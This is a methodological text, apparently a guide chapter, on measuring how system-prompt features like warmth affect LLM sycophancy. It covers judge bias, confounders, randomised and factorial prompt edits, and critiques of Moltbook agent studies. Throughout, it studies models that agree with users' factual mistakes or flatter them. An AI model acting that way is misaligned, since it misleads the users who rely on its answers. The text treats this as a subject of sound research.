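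If she has trusted human labels on both sides of the same prompts, she can compute the covariance on those prompts from the judge's scores and again from the human labels. The judge's covariance minus the human one estimates the sum of the three unwanted terms, and she subtracts that estimate from the judge's covariance across all the prompts. To get a correlation, she corrects the two variances in the same way. Different people should rate the two sides, because a single rater's habits could bias both, as the judge's can.

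With only 40 prompts, having people rate the warmth of all of them is simpler. Then only the agreement scores need correcting, using a random sample of replies to each prompt. Rating a subset of prompts makes more sense for a set as large as the 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' study, where rating all of them would be expensive.

### Unrepresentative samples and biased labels

The correction can make an estimate worse if the labelled sample is not random. Suppose the judge overrates warm replies with emoji by a full point and rates those without emoji correctly. If half the warm replies contain emoji, its average error on warm replies is the 0.50 in the example. A researcher who labels only replies without emoji would find no error under warm prompts and an error of 0.10 under the others. She would then change the estimated difference from 0.60 to 0.70, when the correct difference is 0.20.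 Using labels for one model's replies to correct the judge's scores of another model is also unsafe, since the judge may make different mistakes on each model's replies.

Even with a random sample, the correction estimates the result that human ratings of every text would give. If people also mistake friendly phrasing for agreement, and overrate warm replies by 0.15 points more than other replies, only 0.05 of the corrected difference of 0.20 is real. Random disagreement among raters is less serious when they score the outcome, because it widens the interval without biasing the difference.

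Ludwig and colleagues therefore ask researchers to decide whether any procedure exists, however expensive, whose labels they would trust. A careful reader can probably be trusted to judge whether a reply accepts that antibiotics cure colds. But reasonable people may disagree about what "warmth" means, and if they do, a larger sample of human labels would only measure one definition more precisely.

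### Why dividing by reliability is not enough

Correcting the correlation for unreliability is no substitute for trusted labels, because that correction only multiplies the correlation and so can never bring a false one down to zero. In the earlier derivation, the observed correlation was 0.6ρ + 0.2, where ρ is the true one. Even if a researcher knew that the construct made up exactly 60% of each score's variance and divided by 0.6, she would get ρ + 0.33 instead of ρ. She has to subtract the 0.2 before dividing by 0.6, and she needs the trusted labels to estimate both numbers.

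A second set of LLM scores does not avoid the problem. One noisy measure can correct for the errors in another if their errors are independent, so a researcher might score everything with two differently worded prompts. Ludwig and colleagues consider the independence assumption hard to defend for LLMs, whose labels are correlated across prompts and models.

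## What a correlation can show about causes

Even if no judge's habit affects both scores, and warmth and agreement really correlate at .50 across the 40 prompts, deleting the warm phrases from a prompt might not change its replies. Something else could have produced both the warmth and the agreement.

### Other explanations of the same correlation

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the feature and the behaviour. Suppose half the prompts come from customer-service products and half from tutoring apps. The customer-service prompts average 5.5 for warmth, and because they also tell the model to defer to customers, agreement averages 4.0. The tutoring prompts average 3.5 for warmth and 3.0 for agreement. Within each kind of product, warmth and agreement are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Across all 40 prompts, the variances are then 2 and 0.5 and the covariance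 is 0.5, so

r = 0.5 / √(2 × 0.5) = .50

The kind of product accounts for the whole correlation.

The warmth study rules out two common confounders, task difficulty and the choice of model, because it tests every prompt on the same 50 questions with the same model. A researcher using logs from the live products would have neither control. For example, firms that want a friendly bot may also choose a more agreeable model. Prompt length and the prompt author's skill could be confounders in either design. A long prompt has more room for both pleasantries and rules about deferring to customers. A skilled author may write warmly and also warn the model about false claims, which would hide any harm from the warmth.

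A bot's behaviour can also lead developers to change its prompt. Suppose 100 firms start with prompts that never mention mistakes. In 50 of them, the bot accepts 40% of users' mistakes, and in the other 50 it accepts 10%. The first 50 firms notice the problem and add "correct the user politely", which lowers their rate to 25%. A researcher who collects the prompts now will find a rate of 25% with the rule and 10% without it. The rule will seem to raise acceptance by 15 percentage points, although it lowered it by 15. With dated versions of the prompts, she could compare each product before and after the edit. Revision counts, which dos Santos and colleagues used to find neglected agent files, are especially prone to this problem, because developers probably revise a file most often after something has gone wrong.

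A sample can create a correlation if authors publish only their successes. Suppose half of all prompts are warm, half produce accurate replies, and the two properties are unrelated. If authors publish every prompt with at least one of these properties, all the published cold prompts will produce accurate replies but only half of the warm ones will, so warmth and accuracy will correlate at −.50. Agents can drop out of a sample in a similar way. *The Moltbook Illusion* classed 629 early agents on Moltbook as autonomous because they posted at regular intervals, and 474 of them posted nothing in the later part of the study. Anyone who sampled active agents at that point would have missed three-quarters of the group.

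### What adjustment can do

If the researcher has measured a confounder, she can compare prompts that have the same value for it, or include it in a regression. In the example, comparing customer-service prompts only with one another gives a correlation of zero. Such a comparison requires warmth to vary within each kind of product. If every customer-service prompt were equally warm and every tutoring prompt equally cold, no analysis could separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the product.

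Adjusting for a confounder works only as well as the confounder is measured. Suppose a firm's eagerness to please correlates at .70 with the warmth of its prompt and at .70 with agreement in the replies, and nothing else connects warmth and agreement. The two will then correlate at .70 × .70, or .49. Adjusting for a perfect measure of eagerness would reduce this to zero. If 40% of the variance in the measure is random error, a correlation of .28 will remain, and the researcher may mistake it for an effect of warmth.

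Adjusting for a consequence of the feature can hide a real effect. Suppose the model opens 80% of its replies with praise under warm prompts and 20% under other prompts. Under both kinds of prompt, opening with praise leads it to accept the user's mistake 50% of the time, compared with 10% otherwise. It therefore accepts 42% of mistakes under warm prompts and 18% under the others. A researcher who holds praise constant will find no difference between the prompts and report that warmth has no effect, although deleting the warm phrases would cut acceptance by 24 points.

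The same error can make a feature with no effect look protective. Suppose a model accepts the mistake in 40% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, whether or not the prompt is warm, and there are equal numbers of hard and easy questions. The model opens with praise whenever the prompt is warm or the question is hard. Under warm prompts, every reply opens with praise, and 25% of replies accept the mistake. Under the other prompts, only the replies to hard questions open with praise, and 40% of those accept the mistake. Among replies with praise, warmth therefore seems to lower acceptance by 15 points. Assigning the prompts at random would not prevent this error, because it comes from analysing only the replies with praise.

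Prompt length could be a confounder or a consequence. If complicated products need long prompts, and long prompts accumulate pleasantries, the researcher should adjust for length. If authors lengthened their prompts by adding warm sentences, adjusting for length could remove part of the effect she wants to measure. The correlations can be the same in both cases, so she has to find out how the authors wrote the prompts.

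### Randomised edits

She can avoid most of these problems by changing the warmth herself. She writes a warm and a plain version of each of the 40 prompts and runs the model with both. With human participants, she would usually have to assign each person to one version at random, but a model can answer the same question under both versions without the first run affecting the second. She still needs random assignment when she can't do this, for example with live customers or with agents that keep a memory.

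Pairing the versions also improves precision. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5, 40 pairs give a standard error of 0.08. Comparing 20 warm prompts with 20 others gives a standard error twice as large if the prompts' averages have the same standard deviation.

Because she assigned the warmth, no judge has to rate it, so errors in warmth ratings can't correlate with errors in the agreement scores. She should still have people check that the warm versions read as warmer, because edits can fail, as many did in Motger and colleagues' study of prompt variants.

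The judge of the replies can still exaggerate the effect, for instance by mistaking the friendlier tone of replies to warm prompts for agreement.

To avoid using a judge, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, chose 42,000 factual questions with answers of a word or phrase, which a program could compare with the correct answer. They edited the user's message instead of the system prompt. Fourteen models answered each question without an opinion from the user, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one. The opinions were worded in 21 ways. Changing the user's claimed expertise, the user's authority over the model or the social pressure in the message altered accuracy by at most .02. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it lowered accuracy by .29, to .28. The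 wording with the next largest effect lowered it by .16.

The researchers attribute the .29 drop in accuracy to presenting the opinion as shared, but this wording also changes the question. A user who says "we" think the answer is X and then asks what "we" think has arguably already given the answer, so a model that replies X may only be taking the question literally. Another of the 21 wordings also begins "We think the answer is X" but asks what "you" think. It lowered accuracy by no more than .16, so at least .13 of the drop comes from replacing "you" with "we" in the question.

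### Bundled changes and placebo rewrites

A bundled change is an edit that alters several things at once. For example, adding warmth to a prompt usually makes it longer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight system prompts on two models. A prompt that asked for warmth in every reply lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same prompt raised accuracy in maths from 39.0% to 64.6% and lowered it in medical reasoning from 43.4% to 21.7%. The researchers think it helped with maths because it was detailed and gave the model a structure for its reasoning. Their baseline prompt also told the model to avoid emotional language, so they were comparing two instructions about tone, rather than a prompt that asked for warmth with one that didn't mention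 tone.

To separate the effect of warmth from that of detail, a researcher can compare the warm prompt with a placebo rewrite, a neutral prompt with the same length, layout and level of detail. If an LLM writes the warm version, it should also write the placebo, because it may tidy the grammar or reorder the rules when it rewrites a prompt. Motger and colleagues included this kind of control by also requesting rewrites that left each measure unchanged. Any placebo might itself affect the scores, so using several is safer.

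Shi and colleagues did use a placebo in a second experiment, in which they trained three models further on 15,870 conversations that users had shared. They used either the original replies, as the placebo, or the same replies rewritten to be warm. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in maths fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original replies and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Across the three models and the ten benchmarks that don't measure empathy, the warm version scored higher than the placebo in 16 of 30 comparisons, lower in 11 and the same in three. Without the placebo, warmth would have appeared to cause losses that also occurred with training on the original replies.

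This weakens the evidence from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, which found more errors after similar training, but does not refute it. That study used only 1,617 conversations. Training on almost ten times as many may have done more general damage and made any effect of warmth harder to see.

Conditions that differ in their prompts can also differ in procedure. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a single system prompt made GPT-4o sycophantic. The neutral version had no instruction about taking a stance, and a second LLM call removed validating language from its replies. That call may also have made the replies shorter or flatter. The comparison would have been fairer if the sycophantic replies had also gone through a second call that made only minor corrections.

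Even a single sentence's effect may come partly from its wording rather than the property it represents, so researchers should test several wordings. *SyPS* did this for three of its cues. On one dataset, its original anti-sycophancy sentence lowered the measure of sycophancy by .196, and two paraphrases lowered it by .182 on average, so this effect doesn't depend much on the exact words.

### Varying several features independently

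A factorial design deliberately crosses the features that usually come bundled. With two features, the researcher writes four versions of each prompt. The average agreement scores might be:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Warm | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The long warm prompt scores 0.5 higher than the short plain one, but length accounts for 0.4 of the difference and warmth for only 0.1. Every reply contributes to both estimates, so the design needs fewer replies than two separate experiments of the same precision. If the long warm prompt scored 4.0 instead of 3.5, warmth would add 0.6 in long prompts and 0.1 in short ones. A study that used only short prompts would miss this interaction.

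*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) crossed five subject areas, seven kinds of pressure (such as flattery and hostility), two levels of stakes and three levels of user openness. This gave 210 combinations with 14 to 16 test messages each. To estimate the average effect of stakes, the researchers could compare 1,652 messages at one level with 1,646 at the other, and both groups had almost the same mix of subjects, pressures and openness. An estimate for a single combination would be based on only about 15 messages.

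When there are too many combinations of features to test them all, researchers can draw each feature at random. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) created 500 user profiles by sampling traits such as education and socioeconomic status independently. In real populations these two traits are correlated, which would make their effects hard to separate.

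The analysis is usually a regression with a coefficient for each feature. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues used one in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) to study how eleven LLMs judge descriptions of people. They sampled 200 answers per description from each model and clustered the standard errors by description, so that repeated answers to one description did not count as independent observations. The direction of an effect sometimes differed between models. In one survey, most models rated unemployed people lower, as human respondents did, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B rated them highest.

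A randomised experiment on one model shows what an edit does to that model, and other models may respond differently. *FIGS* (2026) gave four assistants three differently worded prompts that asked for accuracy. All three reduced sycophancy in every assistant, by 22 to 65 percentage points, but the side effects varied. In a second set of scenarios, which tested for a different fault, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol failed significantly more often under all three prompts. Grok 4.6's failure rate rose from 28% to 50% under a three-sentence prompt but did not rise under one that explicitly allowed warmth. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no significant change under any of the three prompts, so an experiment on DeepSeek alone would have missed this side effect.

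### The thirteen-agent experiment

In a study published in May 2026, Wilson and colleagues also assigned the features of the thirteen OpenClaw agents they ran on Moltbook. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9.3 words for a persona called Oracle to 261.5 for one called Explainer. They conclude that SOUL.md affects behaviour more than the choice of model or the rules in AGENTS.md.

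Each condition has only one agent, and running about 400 sessions per agent does not make up for that. The sessions are also not independent, because OpenClaw carries an agent's context over from one session to the next. For example, an agent that happens to get replies in a philosophy community may keep returning there.

Suppose the standard deviation of post length is 60 words between sessions, and 20 words between the long-run averages of agents with identical files. Drifter and Ghost, two agents with different rules in AGENTS.md, averaged 66 and 93 words. Two agents with identical files would typically differ by about 29 words, so this gap of 27 could easily be chance, even though it would be more than six standard errors if the sessions counted as independent observations. The gap of 252 words between Oracle and Explainer is far too large to be chance.

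However, that gap partly reflects the styles written into the two personas. Oracle's file contains the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", while Explainer's contains the principle that every idea deserves to be fully unpacked. The researchers say that personas had the widest effect because they directly encode the desired style. Oracle's file also forbids questions, and Oracle asked none. The agent that ran on GPT 5.4 also asked none, though its files contain no such rule, so the same score can come from an instruction or from a model's default behavior.

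The differing wake-up messages, which blur the comparison between models, also affect the comparison between sets of rules. The four agents with modified AGENTS.md files were told to follow those rules but, unlike the control, were not reminded of their SOUL.md personality. These four used phrases of disagreement in 5 to 7% of sentences, compared with 11% for the control. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the default AGENTS.md file makes agents more assertive. But the default SOUL.md file, which all five agents had, permits disagreement, and only the control's message mentioned that file. The different wording could explain the result equally well. It does not affect comparisons within a group, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.7 (216 words) and GPT 5.4 (96 words).

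Ghost posted in eleven communities, more than any other agent. The researchers suggest that it formed no habits because it was instructed to keep no memory between sessions. Drifter had the same memory rules but posted in only five communities, while Maverick, which kept its memory, posted in eight. With only one agent for each combination of memory and autonomy settings, nobody can tell whether the two settings interact or the counts vary by chance.

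### Moltbook's six instruction changes

Moltbook has changed the configuration of thousands of agents at once. Agents regularly fetch a checklist called heartbeat.md from the site and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes, then compared the platform before and after each one, usually over seven days on either side. They conclude that hard limits changed behaviour immediately, while agents ignored soft advice until it became a step in the checklist.

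| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the largest community | Crypto posts there: 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
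| 25 February | Maths puzzle before posts appear; looser rules on following | Posts: 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Checklist redesigned | Posts: 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

This is a natural experiment, because the researchers observed changes that someone else had made. A before-and-after comparison can identify the effect of a change only if nothing else altered behaviour at the same time. Activity on Moltbook was unstable in its first weeks. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until October and found an initial surge, then a long decline in which weekly active agents fell from about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. Activity would therefore have fallen after many of these dates whatever the instructions were.

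The limits on new agents had the largest reported effect, but the kind of agent joining the site also changed that week. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that 73,750 agents posted for the first time on 9 February, when 96% of posts were token transactions, mostly commands to mint crypto tokens. Agents set up to issue such commands have little reason to comment. The limits were 3 posts and 20 comments, yet new agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day. Their other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below what the limits allowed. A cap of 20 could have caused this fall only if a few very active accounts had made nearly all the comments. The limits may have contributed, but the arrival of token-minting agents probably explains much of the change.

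The ban on crypto promotion seems even less effective when compared with the fall in other posts. Crypto posts in the largest community fell by 83%, to 4,167 a day, but their share of its posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts there fell by 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, which a ban on crypto does not explain. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 5,100 a day, so the ban may account for roughly 900 of the daily drop of 19,900.

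The change of 5 February coincided with a flood of spam. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, four accounts posted 118,199 comments that day. The site had also reopened two days earlier, after a security breach and a shutdown of about 44 hours that forced every agent to log in again. Token posts could explain the low share of posts that received comments the following week. Ayan found that 8.2% of token posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts, so if 55% of posts were token posts, the overall share would be the observed 32%.

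The distinction between hard limits and soft advice is also questionable. The comment limit of 31 January was a hard limit and had no visible effect, although the shutdown soon afterwards makes that result hard to interpret. Zerhoudi and colleagues count the March instruction not to post "just because it's been a while" as a structural constraint and the advice to upvote good posts as soft, but both are only sentences in a file. If the size of an effect influences whether an instruction counts as hard, the conclusion that hard constraints work is circular.

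The claim that turning advice into a checklist step makes agents follow it depends on the March redesign, which is very weak evidence for it. The new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority and told agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, and the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change and call the result partly unresolved. They also divided the data at 5 March, the date of the archived copy, so a few days under the new checklist may count as "before".

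Moltbook could run a much better test, because every agent fetches its instructions from the site's server. For a week, it could send the new checklist to a random half of the agents and the old one to the rest. Agents in the two groups would still read each other's posts, so some effects would spread between them. Counting the upvotes each agent gives, rather than receives, would reduce this problem.

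### Uses that need no causal claim

A correlation can be useful even when nobody knows its cause. Suppose a company has 1,000 system prompts and can test only 200 of them for agreement with users' mistakes. If warmth and agreement correlate at .50 and both have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the 200 warmest prompts will include about 87 of the 200 with the most agreement, compared with about 40 in a random sample of 200. Screening by warmth works whether or not warmth causes the agreement.

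Forecasting works the same way, as long as conditions don't change. Luo and colleagues' correlations could slightly improve predictions of an agent's posts from its owner's tweets, whatever causes the resemblance. A forecast based on warmth may fail when the company changes its model, or once prompt authors learn that reviewers look for warmth. They might delete the friendly phrases but keep "never contradict the customer", and the riskiest prompts would then pass the screen.

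Correlations can also help a researcher decide which edits to test first, since she may not be able to run a randomised experiment on each of 50 features. But she shouldn't discard every feature with a correlation near zero. If the firms' rule about correcting users had lowered acceptance from 40% to 10% instead of 25%, prompts with and without the rule would have had the same rate, and the correlation would have been zero even though the rule prevented three-quarters of the errors in the products that adopted it.
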